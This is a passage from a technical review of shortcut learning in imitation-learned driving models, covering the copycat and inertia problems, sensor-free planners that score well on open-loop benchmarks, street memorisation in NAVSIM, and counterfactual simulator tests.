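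Bansal and colleagues' final model also learned from artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. It passed the parked car in 90% of the trials and recovered its position in all of them. But on 10,000 recorded examples, the plain imitator had the smaller error. The researchers also removed stop signs from 20 scenes and other vehicles from another 20, and the final model behaved correctly with and without them. These tests changed one fact at a time and compared the plans, but they covered only two facts.

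### One extra input, all else equal

To test whether the extra information itself does the harm, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same demonstrations, varying only whether they received that information. They used five simple tasks: MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One network in each pair received the expert's previous action along with the normal input, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered screen.

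Both networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they acted on their own, the network without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations increased. The network with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to get there, or never did. In Pong, it played worse despite having lower error on held-out demonstrations. A measurement on MountainCar suggests why the previous action displaces better cues. It carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two quantities the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits.

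For realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues relied on an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang's team trained two networks of the same design on views that included an overhead picture, but gave only one of them the car's past path. That network predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. It also had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, but the collision counts varied so much that this difference alone proves little.

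As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then run versions with different subsets in the environment and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. For driving, such trials would need a simulator. Hiding inputs at random, as ChauffeurNet does, also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but less, and it helped in only one of the three Atari games.

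Hiding whole objects from the model seems to work better than hiding scattered features. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) hid whole objects at a time, such as the score display or a paddle, and needed no trial runs. They tested 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, plain cloning averaged 73%, hiding scattered features 79%, and hiding objects 106%.

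### Cars that stop and do not restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues looked for the same failure in the CARLA simulator. Their network took one front-camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and output steering, throttle and brake. The expert it imitated was a program that had privileged information about the simulation and drove without crashing. The researchers recorded more than 400 hours of the program's driving in one town, kept 100 hours after filtering, and used 10 hours for most experiments.

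Their benchmark, NoCrash, is a closed-loop test in the training town and a second town, with six kinds of weather, two of them new to the network. It has 25 drives at each of three traffic levels (empty, regular and dense). A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision above a fixed force. Running a red light does not end a drive unless it leads to such a collision, so the success rate is a poor measure of how well the car obeys traffic lights.

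Many cars stopped and did not start again, which Codevilla and colleagues called the inertia problem. They counted a failed drive as an instance if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. Networks trained on 10 hours of data did better in most conditions than those trained on 50 or 100, especially in dense traffic and in the new town. All the recordings came from a town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra hours added much repetition and little variety. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repetitive data can strengthen a shortcut, but it does not show that varied data would.

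Leaving out the speed reading would not have solved the problem, because the network needs to know the car's speed to choose between throttle and brake, and one image does not show it. Codevilla and colleagues kept the reading and gave the network a second task, estimating the car's speed from the image. The part that processes images then has to pick out things related to speed, such as free road ahead, a bend or the state of a traffic light, and the driving part can use them too. The success rates below, in per cent, compare the network with and without this second task.

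| Traffic | Training town and weather, without | Training town and weather, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The second task helped everywhere, but in the new town it added 24 points on empty streets and only 2 in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

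Random variation in training affected the results about as much as the remedy did. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twelve times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and report that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting from a network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs cut the variation on empty streets from 23% to 4%, but in dense traffic only to 38%. Of two networks trained on the same 10 hours of recordings, one used more throttle and tended to run into other cars from behind, while the other kept stopping when there was no danger and ran out of time. The recordings evidently fitted both ways of driving about equally well. A small improvement may therefore be due to chance if each method was trained only once.

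### The few frames that matter

The name "copycat problem" comes from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), by Wen, Lin and colleagues. They argue that the problem can arise wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the network receives recent observations. The network then learns to infer the expert's previous action and repeat it.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* proposes training two networks against each other. One is trained to recover the expert's previous action from the driving network's internal features. The driving network is trained to prevent this while keeping the information it needs to predict the next action. The method worked well on six standard control tasks whose inputs were numbers such as joint angles. With images, the case most relevant to cars, the paper reports that the improvement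 was "not significant yet", which left open whether the method works there.

A year later, in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler method in CARLA. They describe the inertia problem as a special case of the copycat problem and attribute it to the tiny fraction of frames in which the expert changes its action. Their method gives those frames more weight in training. In the red-light example, suppose the one frame in which the car sets off counts 200 times. The rule "keep standing" then has a weighted error of about 50% instead of 0.5%. The network that misreads the light in 2% of frames still has an error of about 2%, so training now favours it.

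As expected, plain cloning with a history of observations had larger errors on held-out CARLA recordings than cloning from a single observation at the moments of change, and smaller errors at all other times. The weighted method did much better than cloning with a history at the moments of change and slightly worse elsewhere. Because moments of change are rare, its average error was slightly higher, but it drove far better in the closed loop. When Wen and colleagues removed the speed reading, cloning from a single observation had the largest errors of all, both at the moments of change and elsewhere.

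Wen and colleagues were surprised that the network trained on plain average error had a higher average error on the training data than the weighted network did. It had therefore not found the best fit to the recordings. This supports Spencer and colleagues' argument that poor optimisation accounts for part of what others call causal confusion. It also fits Mobileye's theorem, in which a network that has learned an easy cue takes very long to learn a hard one.

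### Gaze, lane lines and causal adjustment

More recent remedies aim to train the network to respond to the relevant parts of the scene. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA with an eye tracker under the monitor. They used the gaze points to make a mask for each frame, bright where the driver looked at that moment or shortly before or after. During training, an extra loss penalises the network when the activity of its image features does not match the mask. If the driver looked at a red light, for example, the mask would give it more weight than the shopfront beside it. The network does not need an eye tracker once it is trained.

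Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the result in closed loop on ten of Bench2Drive's 44 kinds of situation, which they chose as the most likely to cause causal confusion. The driving score rose by 8.2% over plain cloning on routes from the training data, and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. The abstract's figure of 76% compares this gain with the next best method's, and is not a 76% improvement in driving. They trained only one model per method, so the gains could partly reflect the variation between training runs that Codevilla and colleagues found. They also state that the method is not designed for the copycat problem. A gaze mask marks places in an image, but doesn't indicate how much to rely on a speed reading or on the change from one frame to the next.

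In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the expert's path rather than the network's input. Real paths vary in ways that the scene doesn't explain, and the researchers argue that fitting this noise weakens the link between scene and action. They train their network to choose a target lane. They also train it on a corrected path, in which each recorded waypoint is moved to the nearest point on the lane's centre line if that point is close enough. Another loss penalises plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users.

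In closed loop on Bench2Drive, the method reached a driving score of 78.08 and a success rate of 48.64%. VAD, the 2023 end-to-end model it builds on, scored 42.35 and 15.00%. A fairer comparison is with the same network trained by imitation alone, which had an average success rate of 14.89% on merging and overtaking. The centre-line targets raised this to 25.35%, lane choice to 34.10% and the collision penalty to 54.17%. A version trained without imitation loss reached 33.40%, although its open-loop error was more than three times as large. Comfort was worse than VAD's, with a score of 12.37 against 46.01.

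These gains are large but probably have little to do with copying past motion. Moving a waypoint to the centre line corrects where the car drives but barely changes the expert's timing. If the recorded car is stopped at a light, its corrected waypoints still all lie in one place, so the rule "stay stopped" fits them as well as before. Huang and colleagues use "causal confusion" for any link between the car's behaviour and something other than the main causes of that behaviour, which is much broader than the copycat problem.

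Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, also started from VAD and tried to build a formula from causal inference into the network. Where a context *z*, such as being at a junction, affects both a feature *s* of the scene and the driver's action *y*, the formula is

$$P(y \mid do(s)) = \sum_z P(y \mid s, z)\,P(z)$$

In an invented example, junctions make up 20% of all frames but 90% of the frames in which the car ahead shows brake lights. When those lights are on, the driver brakes 95% of the time at junctions and 70% of the time elsewhere. Simple counting gives a braking rate of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. The formula instead weights junctions and other places by how common they are overall, which gives 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%. This is the rate one would find if brake lights were equally common at junctions and elsewhere.

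Because a network has no ready-made list of contexts, Tang and colleagues made one by running a trained VAD over the training data and grouping its internal features into 19 typical patterns: ten for objects, three for the map and six for the movements of other road users. New modules estimate the part of a feature that these patterns predict and subtract it. The formula removes a bias only if the contexts include its cause. None of the 19 patterns describes the car's own motion, so any effect on the copycat problem would have to be indirect.

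Tang and colleagues tested for this copying by falsifying the speed reading in an open-loop test on nuScenes. With the true speed, the average error was 0.74 metres for the smaller version of VAD and 0.54 for CausalVAD. With the speed set to zero, the errors were 6.94 and 4.80 metres. They take CausalVAD's smaller error as a sign that it depends less on the shortcut, but both errors grew about ninefold. The two models differed clearly only at an absurd reading of 100 metres per second, with errors of 18.31 and 6.01 metres. The test also cannot distinguish copying from legitimate use of the speed, since any planner needs to know how fast the car is going.

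CausalVAD's closed-loop results on Bench2Drive are modest. The driving score rose from 42.73 to 49.83 and the success rate from 14.18% to 19.42%, so about four in five routes still failed. The baseline score is also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues list the same small version of VAD at 34.28. That is 8.45 points below the baseline used for CausalVAD, a larger difference than CausalVAD's gain of 7.10 points.

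All three methods therefore have closed-loop results, but their headline scores do not separate failures to restart from other failures. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) criticize driving research more generally for putting benchmark performance ahead of finding out why models fail. Counting the cars that stand still for eight seconds, as Codevilla and colleagues did in 2019, would measure this failure more directly.

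This check is worth making even when developers have removed the obvious cue. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast drone flight, the network copied the last velocity command it had received. When the researchers withheld that command, the network relied on the measured velocity instead. A car that no longer receives its speed as a number could similarly rely on successive camera images, which also show whether it is moving.

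## Benchmark scores earned without seeing the traffic

A model that only extends the car's own motion can fit recordings well, so a benchmark made from recordings may give it a high score. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* with AD-MLP, a planner that has no cameras or laser scanner. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A very small neural network turns these into a path for the next three seconds.

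AD-MLP's average displacement error on nuScenes was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two leading camera-based models of the time. VAD had a slightly lower collision rate, 0.14% compared with AD-MLP's 0.19%, but that difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The scoring program was also too coarse to measure such a small difference reliably. It drew obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares, so it counted about 2% of the human driver's paths as collisions, although the driver had hit nothing.

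Zhai and colleagues started with past positions alone, which gave an error of 0.97 metres, and then added the other inputs one at a time. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49, velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The command contains part of the answer, because researchers using nuScenes usually set it to "left" when the recorded car ends up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues call their model an "impractical toy" and present it only as evidence about the benchmark.

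### Blank images

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that the past positions given to AD-MLP came from a human driver. They removed these positions to make Ego-MLP, which receives only the ego status, and its error was still just 0.35 metres. They attribute the low error to the car driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes.

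They also tested a trained VAD network more directly by replacing every camera image with a blank one. VAD's scores for detecting objects and drawing the map fell to zero, but its planned paths barely got worse. The last column below shows the share of planned paths that run into the edge of the road, a measure Li and colleagues introduced.

| Planner | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge collisions (%) |
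| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAD, normal images | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD, normal images, no ego status in its planning part | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

VAD had a lower displacement error with blank camera images than without its speed input. This is stronger evidence than AD-MLP's score because it concerns the inputs a trained camera-based network relied on, rather than whether a different network could do without cameras. The cameras still mattered. With blank images, collisions and road-edge collisions both rose by at least half, an increase that the displacement error barely reflected.

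Such a benchmark can also mislead developers. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner of their own to draw the map as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns make up only 13% of the test scenes, so the overall figure got worse, and anyone choosing by that figure would have dropped the map training. The final step in UniAD's published version, which nudges the path away from other road users, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of road-edge collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%.

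Driving without sensors fails in closed loop, as expected. AD-MLP completed none of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without fault. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that it succeeded 1% of the time on another closed-loop benchmark, which rebuilds real traffic scenes in a simulator. AD-MLP also had the largest open-loop error of the models tested there. That benchmark's scenes are more varied than those in nuScenes, so nuScenes' easy roads seem to explain the earlier result at least as much as open-loop testing itself does.

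### What NAVSIM fixed

*NAVSIM* cites these camera-free planners as one reason for building a new benchmark. The benchmark removes easy scenes, replaces the displacement error, and takes the navigation command from the lanes on the map instead of the path the human later drove. A small network given only the ego status scored 65.6 on it, while the models with sensors scored between 83.4 and 84.0. TransFuser, one of the sensor models, scored 81.8 without speed and acceleration as inputs, compared with 83.3 to 84.4 in three ordinary training runs. *NAVSIM* concludes that TransFuser benefits from the ego status but does not depend on it entirely.

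A camera image shows the road itself, with its lanes, kerbs and crossings, which is the same every day. It also shows who is on the road at that moment. An 18-point gap between models with and without sensors could come from either kind of information.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gives a first hint that traffic matters less to the score than expected. PLUTO, a planner that receives the true positions of all objects, scored 87.9 on NAVSIM, against 84.0 for the best of several older end-to-end models. The paper calls this advantage "moderate rather than decisive". But the planners differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the value of knowing where the traffic is.

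### Driving on pictures from other days

Löwens and colleagues found a way to separate the two kinds of information. They began with DrivoR, a camera-based model near the top of the NAVSIM rankings. DrivoR condenses its camera images into 64 short lists of numbers, called tokens. Its planner proposes 64 paths, predicts each path's benchmark subscores, and picks the best path.

Löwens and colleagues built their version, MemoryDrivoR, by running DrivoR's image-processing part over the training drives and storing the tokens with the car's position and heading. In a test, the planner receives no image of the scene. Instead, the program retrieves up to ten stored views recorded within 20 metres of the car, at most one per earlier drive, and gives the planner the location of each relative to the car. A small added network compresses each view to eight tokens, and they briefly retrained the planner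 to use these tokens. The ego status input is unchanged.

Most of the stored views come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. At a pedestrian crossing, they can show the planner that there is a crossing and that the street tends to be busy, but not whether anyone is crossing now.

The table compares DrivoR with its cameras, DrivoR with only the ego status, and MemoryDrivoR. HUGSIM and RealEngine are simulators that produce realistic images from recorded scenes. Löwens and colleagues ran the models trained on NAVSIM v1 in both simulators without further training.

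| Test | Cameras | Ego status only | Ego status and stored views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate (%) | 30.5 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 65.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, inserted road users | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |
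| RealEngine, two cars driven by the model | 63.9 | 51.9 | 43.4 |

On NAVSIM v1, the stored views recover 18.2 of the 20.8 points lost by removing the cameras. MemoryDrivoR also beats the rule-based planner that the PDM score is named after, which scores 89.1 and is given the exact position of every other road user. DrivoR's training includes the benchmark's own subscores, which helps to explain this result. With only one stored view per scene, MemoryDrivoR still scores 89.8. When Löwens and colleagues supplied a detailed map instead of stored views, the score was 86.6. They take the difference as a sign that the views also convey what a place is usually like, such as how crowded it is, but their way of feeding in the map may have worked less well.

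A planner can avoid cars it cannot see partly because, in many scenes, the human driver had already begun to brake when the four seconds started, and the ego status contains that deceleration. Löwens and colleagues examined cases where MemoryDrivoR stopped at a crossing or a red light, and in most of them the car was already braking. The stored view supplied the place to stop. The planner also drives more slowly where traffic is usually dense. Its progress subscore is 86.0, against 90.0 with cameras, and a slower car meets fewer others in four seconds.

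The average also makes dangerous differences look small. The subscore for avoiding at-fault collisions is 98.3 for MemoryDrivoR and 99.0 for the model with cameras. Over the 12,146 test scenes, that gap means about 85 more collisions with other road users, or more if some were with static objects, which are penalized half as much. On a road, this would be a serious difference between two drivers. Löwens and colleagues also sorted the scenes by type, but found no type where the two models clearly differed. MemoryDrivoR was 2.7 points worse behind a lead vehicle, 0.9 worse near cyclists and 0.8 better where vehicles merged, although there were only 135 merging scenes.

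The stored views recover about the same share of the loss on NAVSIM v2. The benchmark's second-stage tests still last only four seconds and begin with a speed and acceleration that suit the location.

### Where stored views are not enough

Bench2Drive routes start with the car standing still, so the ego status is initially uninformative. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes without fault, including all five routes of the type in which a vehicle joins the motorway ahead. These five have little other traffic, and a car can complete them by always slowing down before the junction. The driving score drops most where the model has to respond to someone. It falls from 64.5 to 28.2 with pedestrians and cyclists, compared with a fall from 54.6 to 43.2 for merging and lane changes.

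On Bench2Drive, both versions without cameras tended to choose paths that stayed in place, so the car never set off, much like the cars in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments. Löwens and colleagues therefore made these versions choose the path with the most predicted progress, which raised MemoryDrivoR's score from 26.6 to 34.7. The camera-based DrivoR was their own adaptation, and its score of 61.0 is far below those of the best published models in their comparison, one of which reaches 85.9. Seeing the traffic may therefore improve Bench2Drive scores by more than the table suggests.

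RealEngine gives the clearest comparison because it tests the same networks that did so well on NAVSIM v1. On 14 NAVSIM scenes, MemoryDrivoR matches the camera-based model in open loop but falls 16 points behind it in closed loop, even though the closed-loop test doesn't last any longer. After the first step in closed loop, the ego status reflects the model's own driving instead of the human's, so it no longer gives the model a hint about what the human did.

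In 21 other tests, the testers added road users who were not in the original recording, so neither the stored views nor the human driver's braking can reveal them. MemoryDrivoR scores 28.1 on these tests, worse than the 39.2 of the model with ego status alone. A likely reason is that the stored views give the planner a road to follow, so it is more likely to keep driving into whatever is there. The ego-status model makes far less progress and so has less opportunity to hit anything. The exact ranking deserves little weight because there are only 21 tests.

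HUGSIM shows that length alone does not make a test demanding. MemoryDrivoR's drives on HUGSIM last up to 56 seconds, yet it scores 32.2, compared with 36.4 when cameras are used. Even the ego-status model scores 29.1. The 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes.

Together these results show that a planner can get a very high NAVSIM score without reacting to the current traffic, but not that the camera-based DrivoR ignores traffic. A model that tracks every pedestrian and a model that relies on the road layout and the driver's braking could both score 93. The closed-loop results on RealEngine suggest that DrivoR gets useful information from its cameras that old views lack. But it scored only 53.8 with inserted road users, so this information is not enough for it to handle them reliably. Löwens and colleagues say their experiments "support only a benchmark-level claim", which seems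 right. Finding out what DrivoR itself responds to would require changing the traffic in front of its cameras.

### Testing on the streets used for training

MemoryDrivoR looks up its memories in a file. An ordinary network tested on the streets it trained on might have stored similar memories in its weights.

Researchers first measured this problem in online mapping, where a network uses the car's sensors to map the lanes, road edges and crossings around it. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that 79% of the validation samples and 86% of the test samples in nuScenes lie within five metres of a training sample. The dataset covers about five square kilometres, and its makers split it by drive, not by place. That works for detecting cars, which move between drives, but it means a mapping network can be tested on roads it saw in training.

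Lilja and colleagues divided the same data into separate areas for training and testing, then retrained the networks. The score of MapTRv2, the best camera-based network, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on a 0-to-100 scale of how well the drawn lines match the true ones. On Argoverse 2, a larger dataset with less overlap, it fell from 65.3 to 55.2. They also gave MapTRv2 four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, which added up to 24.9 points on the original division, where training and test streets overlap, but at most 0.7 on the new one.

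Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) did the corresponding study for driving models. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, they report that 89.6% of the NAVSIM v1 test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test scenes come from different parts of the same four cities, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. Then they trained each model twice, once on the original training set and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The original training set often included the same spot, recorded on another drive.

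| Model | Original training set | Separate areas | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and laser scanner) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP serves as a control because it can't recognise a place. Its loss of 1.5 points presumably reflects other differences between the training sets, such as the larger share of scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. Testing both versions on the same scenes also matters, because one set of scenes was easier than the other. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own test set, as is normal for a benchmark, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3.

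The best evidence that the loss comes from remembered places is that DiffusionDrive and DrivoR lost points mainly where an original training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction. In those scenes they lost 6.9 and 4.0 points respectively. In the remaining 1,172 scenes they lost 0.7 and 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ego-MLP lost about the same amount in both groups. If the original training set had simply made the models better drivers, it should have helped them at unfamiliar places too.

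Most of the drop in score comes from scenes where the model fails outright. DrivoR scored zero on 2.7% of the scenes with the original training set and on 5.5% when the training and test areas were separate. About half of its drop came from paths that left the road by less than half a metre, and none came from collisions on the road. In one Boston scene, the car has to cross a wide junction without lane markings. When DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser had trained on drives through this junction, both followed the line those drives had taken. Without that training, one turned right off the road and the other drifted left.

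Two of the models also draw a map of their surroundings, which shows what they have memorized. About 65% of the map area lies outside the camera images or behind an obstacle. Poh and colleagues measured the overlap between the drawn and the true road, where 1 is a perfect match. With the original training set, DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 on the hidden parts and 0.66 on the visible ones, and it scored slightly higher on hidden lane centre lines than on visible ones. When the training and test areas were separate, its score for hidden centre lines fell from 0.35 to 0.10. The network uses sensor data from a single moment, so it could not have drawn the hidden road from images taken a few seconds earlier. In one scene, the networks left out a piece of road that was visible in the camera images because the benchmark's map lacked it.

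Learning to draw the map does not cause the memorisation. When Poh and colleagues removed that task from training, DiffusionDrive still lost about 5.5 points, and Latent TransFuser's loss grew from 3.5 to 5.8 points in the runs they compared.

Memorizing streets can be useful, since human drivers do better on familiar roads and a taxi service that operates in one city can record all of it in advance. But a score that benefits from this memory overstates how well the model would drive somewhere new, and a remembered layout is wrong once the road changes. DrivoR still scores 89.7 in areas it was not trained on, so memory of the streets explains only a small part of its score.

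Using separate areas for training and testing would also not fix the weakness that MemoryDrivoR exposed. Löwens and colleagues point out that on an unfamiliar street, a model can still get the road layout from its cameras and the human driver's braking from the ego status. It can score well there without using much information about traffic.

### The Pittsburgh disagreement

Löwens and colleagues had themselves checked whether the camera-based DrivoR memorises places, and they came to the opposite conclusion. They trained it once on all four NAVSIM cities and once without Pittsburgh, then tested both versions on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM v2. The version that had never seen the city scored 42.7, and the one that had seen it scored 39.0. On Bench2Drive, removing two towns from training changed the driving score in those towns from 61.0 to 61.2. They call memorisation an "unlikely primary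 explanation" of the model's performance. (Gerstenecker and colleagues' PlanT 2.0, another planner for CARLA, did get worse when they held out a town.)

Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment and found large losses, though with other models and other scenes.

| | Löwens and colleagues | Poh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | DrivoR | DiffusionDrive, Latent TransFuser, Ego-MLP |
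| Training data left without Pittsburgh | about 80% | 91% |
| Test scenes | NAVSIM v2, both stages | NAVSIM v1; also the first stage of NAVSIM v2 |
| Images | recorded, then artificial | recorded only |
| Change on NAVSIM v1 | not tested | −10.8, −10.6 and −3.3 |
| Change on NAVSIM v2 | +3.7 | −19.4, −15.9 and −2.9 (first stage only) |

Chance can account for some of the disagreement. Löwens and colleagues give only one score for each training set. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) trained a one-camera DrivoR five times, and its scores on the whole two-stage test averaged 46.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0. About 40% of the scenes are from Pittsburgh. If random variation is independent between scenes, the standard deviation for Pittsburgh would be about 1.6 for one run and 2.2 for the difference between two, so a rise of 3.7 could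 easily be luck. But luck could not make a true loss of 11 points or more look like a rise, and for DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, all nine pairings of training runs on NAVSIM v1 showed a loss.

The choice of model is a more plausible explanation, since Poh and colleagues did not include DrivoR in their Pittsburgh experiment. But they did include it in their comparison of separate areas. In Pittsburgh, it lost 9.1 points where an original training drive had passed and 1.4 where none had, even though its new training set still contained other parts of the city. Each version was trained only once, but the result makes it hard to believe that DrivoR doesn't memorise streets.

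Having trained in Pittsburgh might bring little advantage in the second stage of NAVSIM v2, which uses artificial images. A network might not recognise a street in such an image, or the line it has memorised might be of no use from a starting point off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memorisation affects scores on these re-rendered scenes. They didn't run the second stage, which lacks the laser data that DiffusionDrive needs.

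The artificial images are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the score that Löwens and colleagues report also includes the first stage, which uses real images. Poh and colleagues' two sensor-based models lost 16 to 19 points on that stage. If DrivoR lost a similar amount, the second stage must have more than made up for it. Löwens and colleagues do not give separate Pittsburgh scores for the two stages.

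A fairly modest experiment would settle the matter. Researchers would train DrivoR and Latent TransFuser, which both use only cameras, several times each with and without the Pittsburgh data, then score every version separately on the Pittsburgh scenes of NAVSIM v1, the recorded stage of NAVSIM v2 and the re-rendered stage. If leaving out Pittsburgh lowered Latent TransFuser's scores on the recorded scenes but not DrivoR's, the difference would come from the models. If it lowered both models' scores on recorded scenes but neither's on re-rendered ones, the difference would come from the test. In that case, rendering some images from the recorded car's exact position would show whether the artificial look of the images or the shifted position keeps the network from using what it remembers.

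## Simulator experiments that change one thing in the scene

Simulators make it easiest to change one fact in a scene and compare the model's responses, because researchers can repeat a drive with the same road, traffic and destination while swapping a single object.

Suppose a model gets past 80% of ordinary obstacles and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar obstacles were on different streets, the gap might come from narrower lanes or heavier traffic. If each one replaced an ordinary obstacle in exactly the same place, the obstacle would be the only systematic difference. Researchers who make this swap are setting a variable by hand, which causal inference writes as do(*X*). Chance still affects the results, because CARLA does not reproduce a drive exactly even from the same random seed, as Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) note in *Beyond Infraction Scores*. A single pair of drives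 therefore proves little, and researchers need many pairs or several runs of each.

### Steering for the next point on the route

In an early experiment of this kind, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger traced the success of the best CARLA models to their navigation input (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, 2023). These models finished most of their test routes, which were about 1.5 kilometres long, even though they had learned only from fixed recordings and small steering errors should have built up along the way. The navigation input that CARLA supplies consists of target points, which are positions on the planned route in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average.

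One experiment compared two versions of TransFuser, one trained with target points and the other with plain commands such as "turn right". In two towns that neither version had trained on, the version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never left the route. The version with commands completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

The researchers then forced cars out of their lane and looked at the planned paths. With target points, the path led straight to the nearest point. The expert always drives through these points in the recordings, so aiming for a nearby one predicts the expert's path well. This shortcut can improve the driving because it also brings a straying car back to the centre of the lane.

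Steering toward the next point fails when that point is far away. If the point lay beyond a bend, the models cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane. In one such scene, TransFuser's own drawing of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path still left the road.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected that their model drove worse because one step averages the network's features over the whole scene, which discards information about where things are. Replacing this step raised route completion from 84% to 93% and roughly halved collisions with static objects, from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras reduced these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre. After some further changes, the final model was named TransFuser++.

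The fix only partly worked. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that TransFuser++ still steered aggressively towards a target point in the next lane regardless of the traffic there, and towards one inside an obstacle. When they fed the target points into an earlier stage of the network and supplied three points instead of one, the driving score rose from 34 to 42 on a set of CARLA routes about two kilometres long. But cars strayed from the route more often because they no longer snapped back to the points. This is good evidence that the shortcut had been correcting the steering.

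### Editing a list of objects

Changing one object in a camera image alters many pixels, so it is hard to tell which ones a network responds to. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 with PlanT 2.0, a privileged planner whose main input is a list of boxes. Each box has a position, size, orientation, speed and class, such as "pedestrian" or "static object". The planner also receives the route, the speed limit and a simple drawing of the nearby road. It learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert. PlanT 2.0 succeeds on 83.8% of Bench2Drive routes, so its failures are those of a fairly competent planner.

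In CARLA's standard construction scene, a large warning sign blocks the car's lane, with traffic cones behind it. When researchers moved the whole site to the opposite lane, and then to the right of the car's lane, the planner PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around it as if it were straight ahead. When they left the sign in the car's lane but deleted the cones, the planner did not react. It had learned to respond to cones wherever they stood, rather than to whatever blocks the lane.

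Another test used four scenes with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic in the next lane. The researchers rotated the car by hand and recorded the speed that the network planned. At around 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. The expert starts to pull out only when the road is clear, so in its recordings an angled car coincides with a clear road. This is causal confusion in the strict sense, because the network uses the angle, which results from the decision to go, as a cue to go. In use, a car that has begun to pull out will keep going even if traffic is coming. Training on slightly shifted and rotated examples weakened the effect but did not remove it.

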